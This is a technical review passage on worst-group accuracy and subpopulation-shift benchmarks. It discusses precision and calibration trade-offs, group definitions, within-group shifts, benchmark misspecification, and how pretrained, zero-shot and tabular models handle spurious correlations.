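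Researchers have begun to apply similar validity tests to other benchmarks. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that ERM often does best on popular tests of generalization because their test data lack the harmful changes in spurious correlations they are supposed to contain. This is close to the ERM Failure criterion. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares model rankings across 56 AI benchmarks and checks some of those rankings against earlier results on the same benchmarks. The average rank correlation with the earlier results was 0.74 on ten benchmarks but only 0.25 on four where the answer format affected the score. These figures are rough because only three models were available for the check, but they show why a low correlation between two benchmarks is hard to interpret until each has given similar rankings in repeated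 tests.

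## What worst-group accuracy leaves out

Even if every dataset ranked methods in the same order, the ranking would still be by worst-group accuracy. Treating it as a ranking by reliability means assuming that the score covers the errors that matter, that the groups are the right ones, that each group looks the same in training and in use, and that the test set contains the kind of shift that does harm. Researchers have found cases where each assumption fails, although the fault often lies with the test data rather than the score.

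### False alarms and inflated probabilities

Yang and colleagues compared worst-group accuracy with other scores in SubpopBench. As worst-group accuracy rose, worst-case precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) and calibration tended to get worse.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose 500 of 10,000 patients have a rare disease, and a model gives each patient a risk score. The scores of ill and healthy patients follow two normal distributions with the same spread, and a cutoff halfway between their means classifies 80% of each class correctly. Ordinary training favours a much higher cutoff because healthy patients outnumber ill ones 19 to 1. Training with equal class weights favours the halfway point.

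| | Cutoff with the fewest errors | Cutoff with equal class weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged | 91 | 400 |
| Ill patients missed | 409 | 100 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 45 | 1,900 |
| Healthy patients cleared | 9,455 | 7,600 |
| Accuracy on the worse class | 18% | 80% |
| Average accuracy | 95% | 80% |
| Precision | 67% | 17% |

Both columns use the same risk scores, so the model is no better at telling ill patients from healthy ones. If $s$ is the share of ill patients flagged, $r$ the share of healthy patients flagged and $\pi$ the share of patients who are ill, then

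$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + r\,(1-\pi)}.$$

Worst-group accuracy depends on $s$ and $r$ but not on $\pi$, so a false-alarm rate of 20% counts the same whether the disease is common or rare. With equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, the halfway cutoff would have a precision of 80%.

Calibration suffers because equal class weights multiply the odds of illness by 19. A patient whose true probability of illness is 5% gets a predicted probability of 50%, and a patient at 32% gets 90%. Dividing the predicted odds by 19 after training corrects this, provided the disease is as common among the patients the model is used on as it was in the training data. Precision is harder to repair because, with the same risk scores, any cutoff that reduces false alarms also misses more ill patients. Reducing both errors requires better features.

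The lower cutoff can still be the right choice. It minimizes expected harm if missing an ill patient is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, which is plausible for a deadly but treatable disease. The trade-off also depends on uneven classes. In the earlier example of blurred bird photographs with a 95% spurious correlation, the classes are even, and switching from background to shape raises precision on an evenly mixed test set from 50% to 80%. CheXpert, with its very uneven classes, is closer to the disease example. Retraining the last layer on balanced classes produced the large gain there, but it also lowered average accuracy by 9.5 points.

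### When the groups miss the cause

A low score for one group does not show that group membership causes the errors. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that was more accurate for one sex. Balancing the training data by sex did not help. Later work found that the model relied on chest drains and ECG wires, which were not equally common in men and women. When researchers balanced the test data by these objects, the model did equally well for both sexes.

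Alloula and colleagues recreated this situation in four datasets, each with a label, a spurious attribute and a second attribute. In their version of CheXpert, the label is fluid around the lungs, the spurious attribute is a pacemaker and the second attribute is sex. The spurious attribute matches the label in 95% of training examples with one value of the second attribute and in 80% of those with the other value. All eight combinations of label and attributes are equally common in the test data.

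The study trained 306 models using ERM and four methods that need group annotations, with up to 15 ways of defining the groups. For the two values of the second attribute, the table shows the lower accuracy and the gap between the two accuracies. The results are averages for group DRO and resampling.

| Groups used in training | Lower accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 70.5% | 6.4 |
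| Second attribute | 69.4% | 7.2 |
| Second attribute and label | 69.9% | 7.4 |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 |
| Spurious attribute and label | 77.9% | 3.2 |
| All three | 79.2% | 2.0 |

To narrow the gap between men and women, it was therefore better to group the training data by pacemaker and disease than by sex. The small losses relative to ERM in the table are within the variation between runs. Some losses elsewhere were larger. With a method that aligns features across groups, grouping the digit images by the second attribute lowered the area under the ROC curve by up to 0.14. (This area is the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one.)

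Alloula and colleagues report that grouping by the second attribute did harm in 10 of 16 experiments and had no effect in "the remaining 4", which leaves two experiments unaccounted for. Using random groups was also generally worse than using no groups, so some of the harm probably comes from the methods themselves.

Their explanation is that a grouping helps if new group weights can bring the training mix close to the even test mix. If $p_c$ is the share of combination $c$ after reweighting, the remaining distance is

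$$D = \sum_{c=1}^{8} \frac{1}{8}\log\frac{1/8}{p_c}.$$

(The paper's formula for this divergence has the two distributions swapped, but its figures match the formula given here.) The original training mix has a $D$ of 0.527. Balancing the second attribute doesn't change $D$, because that attribute's two values are already equally common and the correlation within each stays the same. Balancing the combinations of spurious attribute and label lowers $D$ to 0.113, and balancing all eight combinations lowers it to zero.

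Across datasets, this distance correlated with performance with a strength of 0.73 to 0.97. But most groupings have a $D$ of either 0.527 or close to 0.113, so the correlation mainly reflects the difference between groupings that address the spurious attribute and those that do not. Calculating $D$ also requires knowing the harmful attribute and the test mix, which is rarely possible in practice.

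### Coarse and fine groups

Alloula and colleagues compared coarse groups with fine ones in CivilComments, which has annotations at several levels of detail. For gender, the coarse groups were based on any mention of gender, while the fine ones separated mentions of men from mentions of other genders. For religion, they compared any mention of religion with mentions of Christianity. The level of detail made no significant difference to group DRO or resampling, so splitting groups further is unlikely to harm training with these two methods, at least in this setting.

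The choice of groups matters more when the groups define the score, because a coarse group can hide a smaller group with low accuracy. The earlier grouping of Waterbirds images by label alone hid the waterbirds on land in this way. But when groups are very small, as in NICO++, a few test images can determine the worst-group accuracy.

### When equal accuracy misleads

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) argues that equal performance across subgroups is an unreliable sign of fairness. The argument uses causal graphs, which are diagrams showing which variables influence others. In the simplest case, the same symptoms indicate the same risk in every group, but some groups have more cases that are hard to judge.

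For example, suppose one set of symptoms means a 5% risk of illness and another means a 60% risk. The best prediction is "healthy" for the first set, which is right 95% of the time, and "ill" for the second, which is right 60% of the time. If 90% of young patients and 50% of old patients have the low-risk symptoms, the best possible accuracies are

$$0.9 \times 95\% + 0.1 \times 60\% = 91.5\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.5 \times 95\% + 0.5 \times 60\% = 77.5\%.$$

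No model that uses these symptoms can do better for either group. A model with 77.5% accuracy for both would look fairer, but it would be 14 points worse for the young and no better for the old. When we reweight the old patients to have the same mix of symptoms as the young, the best model scores 91.5% for both groups. Pfohl and colleagues recommend such weighted comparisons alongside the usual ones.

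Biased data can undermine both kinds of comparison. If a person's chance of entering the dataset depends on both illness and group, a model that is optimal for each group in the data can be systematically wrong about the wider population. Finding this error requires assumptions about how people entered the dataset.

This argument applies more to equal accuracy than to worst-group accuracy. The best model in the example also has the highest possible worst-group accuracy, and reaching that maximum doesn't require equal accuracy across groups. It therefore still makes sense to compare models on the same groups. But no model can exceed 77.5% on the old patients, so a low score alone doesn't show that a model has a correctable fault.

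Groups that combine label and attribute raise a further problem, because equal accuracy then means equal error rates among the ill and equal error rates among the healthy. Pfohl and colleagues analyse six settings without biased selection, and the best predictor is guaranteed to meet this condition in only one, where the disease is more common in some groups but looks the same in all of them, and the model does not use group membership.

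### When a group changes from the inside

Worst-group accuracy covers every possible mix of the test groups, but it says nothing about what happens if the contents of a group change. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, changed only the smallest group in three datasets:

- **CMNIST:** they rotated the group's test images by 90 degrees.
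- **Waterbirds:** the training images of waterbirds on land show only waterfowl, and the test images only seabirds.
- **CelebA:** the blond men in the training set have no glasses, while those in the test set all wear them.

The table shows worst-group accuracy before and after the change for methods that use group annotations. PDE starts with a small, balanced part of the training data and gradually adds the rest.

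| Method | CMNIST | Shifted | Waterbirds | Shifted | CelebA | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 73.1% | 65.9% | 90.6% | 91.7% | 89.3% | 59.8% |
| LISA | 73.3% | 42.9% | 89.2% | 79.1% | 89.3% | 60.6% |
| DFR, with training data | 59.8% | 28.0% | 90.2% | 89.2% | 80.7% | 50.3% |
| PDE | 72.6% | 65.3% | 90.3% | 84.4% | 91.0% | 56.3% |
| Hierarchical method | 73.6% | 71.8% | 90.8% | 93.7% | 90.4% | 72.1% |

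PDE has the highest score on the original CelebA but loses almost 35 points when the blond men wear glasses. Group DRO loses almost 30 points with the same change, but its average accuracy only falls from 92.6% to 92.4% because that average weights groups by their share of the training set.

According to Jo and colleagues, group DRO seems to improve under the shift on Waterbirds because the original dataset wrongly labels three species of landbird as waterbirds. With corrected labels, group DRO scores 94.1% on the original split, and the shift lowers its score by 2.4 points. The label errors therefore affected its score more than the change of species did.

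The hierarchical method trains for changes within groups as well as changes in their shares. For each image, it moves the network's features $z(x)$ a short distance in a direction that increases the loss, then trains on the result. In a slightly simplified form, its objective is

$$\min_f \max_\beta \sum_g \beta_g\, \mathbb{E}_{P_g}\left[\max_{\lVert z' - z(x)\rVert \le \epsilon_g} \ell(h(z'), y)\right], \qquad \epsilon_g = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}},$$

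where $h$ is the last layer. Setting $\epsilon$ to zero gives group DRO. The permitted distance $\epsilon_g$ is larger for small groups, because a few examples are a poor guide to what a group can look like. For the 56 waterbirds on land, it is about eight times as large as for the 3,498 landbirds on land.

The hierarchical method does best on all three shifted datasets. It has a clear lead on CelebA, where it beats LISA by 11.5 points, but still loses 18 points there. Its lead over group DRO on CMNIST is less certain, because it is smaller than the standard deviation of group DRO's score, which is 8.2 points.

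The CelebA change can also be described as a missing combination. If glasses are a second attribute, blond men with glasses are a group with no training examples, which is a case of attribute generalization. Whether a shift counts as a change within a group therefore depends partly on how finely one divides the data. The experiment also supports the use of worst-group accuracy, since the failure showed up in that score once the test set contained the relevant images.

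### Test sets without the harmful shift

On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on shifted data. Researchers call this pattern accuracy on the line, and some have taken it as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* attributes the pattern to test data in which these correlations don't change in harmful ways. It derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal a model's reliance on spurious features, and finds that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold.

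A related workshop paper by Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024), *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes one such condition in words. The spurious correlation must be reversed in the test data, or its signal must be weak enough relative to the noise.

The blurred birds show why slightly weakening the correlation in the test set is not enough to detect a shortcut. One model uses only shape and is right 80% of the time everywhere. Another uses only the background, which matches the bird in 95% of the training images. If the background still matches in 85% of the test images, the second model is more accurate on both sets. If it matches in only 50%, the second model is more accurate on data like the training set but less accurate on the test. The order changes at 80%, where the background is as reliable as the shape. If the background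 matches in more than 80% of a benchmark's test images, the model that uses the shortcut gets the higher score.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an account of the research on misspecified benchmarks, reports that many of the image datasets examined in DomainBed and WILDS show accuracy on the line, a strong correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. It also reports spurious correlations in CivilComments. The researchers recommend choosing benchmarks without accuracy on the line, which can come from natural interventions such as a pandemic, and not relying on averages over several datasets. However, the absence of this pattern is not enough to show that a benchmark is well specified, because noisy labels could also weaken the correlation.

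This criticism mainly concerns average accuracy on a whole test set. Worst-group accuracy usually avoids it when groups combine label and attribute, because some groups then contain only examples whose attribute points to the wrong label, such as waterbirds on land backgrounds. This works only if someone has annotated the harmful attribute.

### Large subsets where better models do worse

Average accuracy can also hide harmful correlations that the test set does contain. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports real datasets where higher accuracy on familiar data went with lower accuracy on shifted data. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks for this pattern inside test sets where the two accuracies seem to rise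 together.

Their method, OODSelect, starts with hundreds or thousands of models trained on the same task. Let $z_{ij}$ be 1 if model $i$ is right about shifted test example $j$ and 0 otherwise, and let $s_j$ be 1 if the example is selected. For a chosen subset size $S$, the accuracy of model $i$ on the subset is

$$a_i(s) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_j s_j z_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j s_j = S.$$

OODSelect searches for the subset with the lowest correlation between $a_i(s)$ and accuracy on familiar data. Because trying every subset is impossible, it lets each $s_j$ vary between 0 and 1 and improves the selection by gradient descent. Before calculating the correlation, it transforms the accuracies to give more weight to differences near 0% and 100%.

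The table shows the largest subset that Salaudeen and colleagues found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower. Camelyon17 appears twice, with a different test hospital each time.

| Dataset | Shifted test examples | Largest subset | Share | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% | 1,800 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% | 710 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% | 944 |
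| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% | 4,200 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% | 944 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife photographs) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% | 2,980 |
| PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% | 2,804 |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation is 0.86 on the full test set but −0.60 on the subset of 55,000 images. Both can be true if accuracy on the other 16,433 images rises steeply enough. A model has to gain more than 3.3 percentage points on those images for each point it loses on the subset to raise its total accuracy.

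Because OODSelect searches for negative correlations, it might find them by chance. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore selected the examples with one set of models and measured the correlation with another. The result held, though its strength changed, when the two sets of models had different kinds of architecture. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. The examples that models misclassified most often had a correlation near zero, so the selected examples were not simply the hardest ones. That comparison also makes mislabelled examples a less likely explanation. They could produce a negative correlation because better models would disagree with wrong labels more often.

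It is less clear what the subsets have in common. In Terra Incognita, the selected images include partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the excluded ones look more like the training data, with bobcats centred in the frame in daylight. The X-ray subset has almost the same share of healthy patients as the full test set, 39% compared with 38%. A category of pleural conditions is more common in it, at 68% compared with 61%, but the difference is too small to define the subset. When Salaudeen and colleagues asked language and vision models to describe the subsets, the answers were inconsistent and included "x-ray or radiographic" for VLCS, a collection of everyday photographs.

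One objection is that a correlation that helps on the test data as a whole is not spurious. Salaudeen and colleagues reply that a harmful association, such as one between occupation and gender, can be common in both training and test data. A model that relies on it will then do well on average but badly on people who don't fit the association. They recommend treating the large subsets as separate test sets, which applies the reasoning behind worst-group accuracy to unannotated groups.

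### Predicting accuracy without labels

If a model's accuracy could be estimated from its outputs on unlabelled data from the place of use, that would be a cheaper way to detect such failures. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods for this in *ODP-Bench*, using 29 datasets and 1,444 trained models. Some methods rely on a model's confidence, and others on how often different models agree. The benchmark scores each method by the rank correlation between predicted and actual performance, which is 1 if the method puts the models in exactly the right order.

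Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert had the three lowest averages of all 29 datasets. For each of these, Yu and colleagues tested only on one group known to be difficult, such as waterbirds on land. The last column below averages only the five methods they considered suitable for single-label test sets.

| Test data | All ten methods | Five suitable methods |
|---|---|---|
| NICO++ | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| PACS | 0.55 | 0.72 |
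| Waterbirds, waterbirds on land | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| CelebA, blond men | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| CheXpert, ill women | −0.25 | −0.50 |

The methods fail partly because the test images all have the same label. Two of the ten methods compare a model's predictions on the test data with the mix of labels in the validation data. If every test image shows a waterbird, a perfect model predicts only waterbirds. Those predictions differ greatly from the validation mix, so both methods give the model a low score. Their correlations on Waterbirds are −0.96 and −0.88.

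The five suitable methods also do much worse on these groups than on PACS, so the single label cannot be the whole explanation. When Yu and colleagues tested them on one PACS category at a time, where there is no strong spurious correlation, the methods averaged 0.64 to 0.79. A likely reason for the difference is misplaced confidence. A model that has learned to associate blond hair with women can classify a blond man as not blond with high confidence, so its confidence can't be used to detect the error. Measuring accuracy on such a group still requires labelled examples from it.

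## Whether the results carry over to larger pretrained models

Most published rankings come from ResNet-50 and BERT. The standard ResNet-50 is pretrained on ImageNet-1K, which has 1.2 million labelled photographs, whereas many current models are pretrained on billions of images. This extra pretraining could raise worst-group accuracy under every type of shift or only under some. It also makes it harder to say which type of shift a dataset tests, and could change which methods are worth using.

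### More pretraining data in SubpopBench

In 2023, Yang and colleagues compared 11 combinations of network and pretraining on three of their image datasets. The cleanest comparison is between versions of one architecture, the vision transformer ViT-B, pretrained on different collections of labelled images. The three collections are ImageNet-1K, its larger version ImageNet-21K, and SWAG, which consists of public Instagram posts with their hashtags as labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy with known attributes.

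| Pretraining data | Images | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, DFR | NICO++, ERM | NICO++, DFR | CheXpert, ERM | CheXpert, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 1.2 million | 51.2% | 80.4% | 20.0% | 0.0% | 40.4% | 70.1% |
| ImageNet-21K | 14 million | 69.9% | 87.2% | 48.0% | 18.0% | 47.5% | 69.1% |
| SWAG | 3.6 billion | 82.7% | 87.5% | 50.0% | 34.0% | 48.7% | 72.5% |

ERM scored 31.5 points higher on Waterbirds and 30.0 higher on NICO++ with the largest pretraining collection than with the smallest, but only 8.3 higher on CheXpert. Waterbirds mainly tests spurious correlation, NICO++ has rare and missing combinations, and CheXpert has very uneven classes. The results suggest that pretraining helps less with class imbalance than with the other two types of shift. That would make sense, because better features make a model less uncertain and so less likely to be misled by the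 background, but they don't change the class proportions in the final training data.

However, the datasets also differ in subject. Instagram has many photos of birds and everyday objects but few chest X-rays, which alone may explain why pretraining helped less on CheXpert. One dataset per type of shift is not enough to separate the effect of the shift from the effect of the subject. The NICO++ scores are also imprecise because its test groups are small.

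The comparison between methods is more consistent. DFR beat ERM in all 11 combinations on Waterbirds and CheXpert, but in only one on NICO++, so its strengths and weaknesses in the earlier results do not depend on one particular pretrained network. Its lead on Waterbirds did shrink from 29.2 points with ImageNet-1K to 4.8 with SWAG, but on CheXpert it was still 23.8 points with SWAG.

Part of ERM's gain on Waterbirds comes from a low starting point. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-1K reached 76.5%, 6.2 points below the transformer pretrained with SWAG. On CheXpert, the same ResNet-50 reached 59.2%, higher than any ERM-trained transformer in the table.

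The amount of pretraining data alone does not explain the gains. A ViT-B pretrained with CLIP on 2.3 billion image-caption pairs scored 39.6% on Waterbirds with ERM, 43 points less than one pretrained with SWAG. Retraining its last layer with DFR raised the score to 75.5%, so its features already separated the two kinds of bird fairly well.

More pretraining text did not help on CivilComments either. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained on much more text. With ERM and known attributes, it scored 63.1% on the worst group, compared with 66.2% for BERT and 14.7% for GPT-2.

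Large language models also allow one to change the prompt instead of training the model. Marchenko and Somov found four group-specific gains and checked each on two other models. None carried over to either model, so a prompt that helps the worst group with one model may not help it with another.

### Zero-shot classification

A zero-shot model classifies images without any training on the task. CLIP does this by comparing an image with a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a square". If $\phi_I$ turns images into vectors, $\phi_T$ does the same for text, and $t_c$ describes class $c$, the prediction is

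$$f(x) = \arg\max_c\ \text{sim}\big(\phi_I(x), \phi_T(t_c)\big),$$

where sim measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. LLaVA and GPT-4o instead answer a written question about the image.

Jeon and colleagues included larger pretrained models in their 2025 study. The table shows average accuracy, using each model's best result from up to three prompts.

| Dataset | Task | CLIP-large | LLaVA-1.5 | GPT-4o |
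|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 3 shapes | 90.9% | 86.4% | 92.8% |
| Shapes3D | 4 shapes | 85.4% | 74.6% | 94.8% |
| SmallNorb | 5 kinds of object | 86.0% | 90.1% | 80.2% |
| CelebA | Sex | 97.6% | 98.9% | 93.8% |
| DeepFashion | Dress or not | 71.3% | 91.3% | 51.3% |
| iWildCam | Animal species | 13.7% | 4.6% | 51.8% |
| fMoW | Building or land use | 23.5% | 16.3% | 25.6% |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour or not | 50.0% | 51.1% | 58.1% |

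The three zero-shot models did well on most of the five controlled datasets, listed first, and badly on the three natural ones. On Camelyon17, CLIP did no better than guessing. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained in the ordinary way on each task beat all three zero-shot models on the natural datasets, reaching 59.5% on iWildCam, 41.1% on fMoW and 84.4% on Camelyon17.

The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. LLaVA's accuracy on dSprites ranged from 49.0% to 86.4% depending on the prompt, so reporting its best result overstates how well it typically does. GPT-4o's low score on DeepFashion may also be due to wording, since one of the prompts is about whether a person is wearing a dress, while the two labels given in the paper are "skirt" and "others".

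These scores cannot show which type of shift a zero-shot model handles best. In the controlled experiments, only the training set changes from one shift to the next, and a zero-shot model is not trained on it. Its accuracy is therefore the same under every shift, and only the gap between it and the trained models varies. Most methods with ImageNet pretraining beat the zero-shot models when some attribute values were rare or missing, but did worse when the training set contained a spurious correlation. Zero-shot models have an advantage there because they are not trained on a small dataset in which 99% of the examples fit the correlation. They may still have learned other correlations from their own pretraining data.

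Jeon and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaVA on the natural datasets using LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights. This raised its accuracy to 91.1% on iWildCam, 72.7% on fMoW and 95.3% on Camelyon17, higher than any conventional network in the study. But fine-tuning also exposes the model to imbalances in the new training data, and the experiment did not vary those imbalances. The zero-shot results are also a poor guide to what multimodal models can do in late 2026, because GPT-4o dates from 2024.

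### Model size and data size in 194 models

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) reports zero-shot tests of 194 public models that match images with text. The models range from 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters and from 13 million to 12.8 billion training examples.

One test was the usual hair-colour task in CelebA. The other was UrbanCars, a dataset of composite images with two spurious attributes instead of one. The task is to tell urban car types, such as sedans, from country ones, such as pickups. Each car appears on an urban or country background, next to an urban or country object such as a traffic light or a cow. The combinations of car type, background and object make eight groups. The table shows rank correlations across the models.

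| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of pretraining examples | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models were more accurate on ImageNet but hardly better on the worst group of UrbanCars. The best model on CelebA, which was not trained on that dataset, reached 89.2% accuracy on the worst group, close to DFR's 90.4% in SubpopBench. However, 89.2% is the highest of 194 test scores, and models that did well on CelebA did not always do well on UrbanCars.

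Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in network size. On average, moving to a larger network raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.6 points but lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.6 points on CelebA and 4.2 on UrbanCars. The effect on UrbanCars differed between model families. In all five sets of SigLIP and SigLIP2 models, the largest model did worse than the smallest, by 19.5 points on average. In the six sets of CLIP and CLIPA models, the largest did better in four, the same in one and 45.6 points worse in the last. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general rule that larger models are less robust.

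A bias toward one label can also lower worst-group accuracy in a zero-shot test. Suppose a model scores each car by how much better it matches the urban descriptions than the country ones. Whatever the background, urban cars have an average score of 1 and country cars an average of −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. With a cutoff of zero, the model classifies 84% of each group correctly. If the wording of the prompts adds 1 to every score, accuracy rises to 98% for urban cars and falls to 50% for country cars. Worst-group accuracy drops by 34 points, although the model doesn't use the background. This resembles the effect of class imbalance more than that of a spurious correlation.

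An analysis by group suggests that context does matter. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when background and object both matched the car, and 0.16 when neither did. But the prompts also mattered. With 80 general templates instead of the original one, the correlation between size and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 0.05 to 0.19, which would be statistically significant with this many models.

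Sarridis and colleagues also conclude that careful selection of the pretraining data improves robustness by up to 25 points. This figure compares models trained on the filtered DFNDR-2B, whose worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars averages 78.7%, with models trained on the unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B, which average 54.1%. The two sets of models also differ in other ways, so the gap is not due to the data alone. The filtered DataComp-1B and the unfiltered CommonPool-1B come from the same source, and models trained on either dataset average 62.0%.

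### When the pretraining data are unknown

The four types of subpopulation shift are defined for a single training set. A pretrained model has at least two, one for pretraining and one for the task, and often only the task data is public. A group that is rare in the task data may be well represented in the pretraining data. For example, Waterbirds has 56 training images of waterbirds on land, but if one web image in a million showed such a bird, a pretraining set of two billion images would contain 2,000 of them.

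The same applies to groups that are missing from the final training set. Waterbirds-100% has no training images of waterbirds on land, but pretraining data from the web probably includes some. The gain on NICO++ from SWAG is therefore ambiguous. The model may have learned features that carry over to new combinations of object and context, or its Instagram pretraining data may have included those combinations. Only the first would be evidence of attribute generalization.

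Counting groups in the pretraining data would help, but captions and hashtags don't reliably identify what an image shows. A photograph of a gull on a beach may have a caption that mentions neither. Measuring how strongly birds and backgrounds are correlated in such a collection would require annotating a sample of the images.

Test images may also be part of the pretraining data, in which case a high score may reflect memorization as well as robustness. Alloula and colleagues trained a classifier on the features of two large radiology models and tested it on X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. They believed that neither model had been trained on the test images, but could not be certain.

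Classifying a shift relative to the final training set is still useful for deciding how to reweight or collect data for the task, but it doesn't show what is new to the model. To test that, researchers could remove a group from a public pretraining collection and retrain the model, or use test images made after pretraining ended.

### Tabular foundation models

Pretrained models for tables offer a cleaner test because some of them, including TabPFN, learn only from synthetic data. They cannot have seen the people or transactions in a real test set during pretraining. In October 2026, Kim and colleagues tested TabPFN on five public datasets, with tasks such as predicting whether a person has a high income. They paired each yes-or-no attribute with the label to form four groups, then averaged the results over attributes and datasets.

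| Method | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (a standard method based on decision trees) | 72.9% | 46.0% |
| TabPFN-3 | 73.8% | 47.9% |
| TabPFN-3 with ordinary fine-tuning | 73.9% | 48.0% |
| TabPFN-3 with robust adaptation | 79.3% | 72.6% |

Pretraining alone therefore gave TabPFN hardly any advantage over XGBoost on the worst group. The last row shows Kim and colleagues' method, which needs no attribute annotations. It clusters the training examples of each class by their internal features, then applies group DRO with the clusters as groups. It changes only 8,320 parameters (0.016% of the model), which control how much weight the model gives each labelled example when it makes a prediction.

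The gain came from the training objective, not from the choice of parameters. Kim and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 47.3% when they trained the same 8,320 parameters with ERM. Training the whole model gave 48.0% with ERM and 69.0% with group DRO. This resembles the results from last-layer retraining on images.

It is less clear which type of shift the method corrects. Each cluster belongs to a single class, so giving more weight to high-loss clusters can also give more weight to a rare class. The main comparison omits a version of TabPFN that only balances the classes, so some of the gain may come from correcting class imbalance, as it did on CheXpert.

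The method also raised worst-group accuracy on the five datasets for four other tabular models, by 15 to 22 points. Results were mixed on a task that predicts income in three US states. For TabPFN trained and tested within one state, worst-group accuracy rose from 59.9% to 70.4% in Arizona and from 63.5% to 71.9% in Michigan, but fell from 77.0% to 70.9% in Massachusetts. Worst-group accuracy also fell, from 71.9% to 66.4%, when TabPFN was trained on Massachusetts and tested on Michigan. Unmodified TabPFN had its highest worst-group accuracy in the two settings where accuracy fell.
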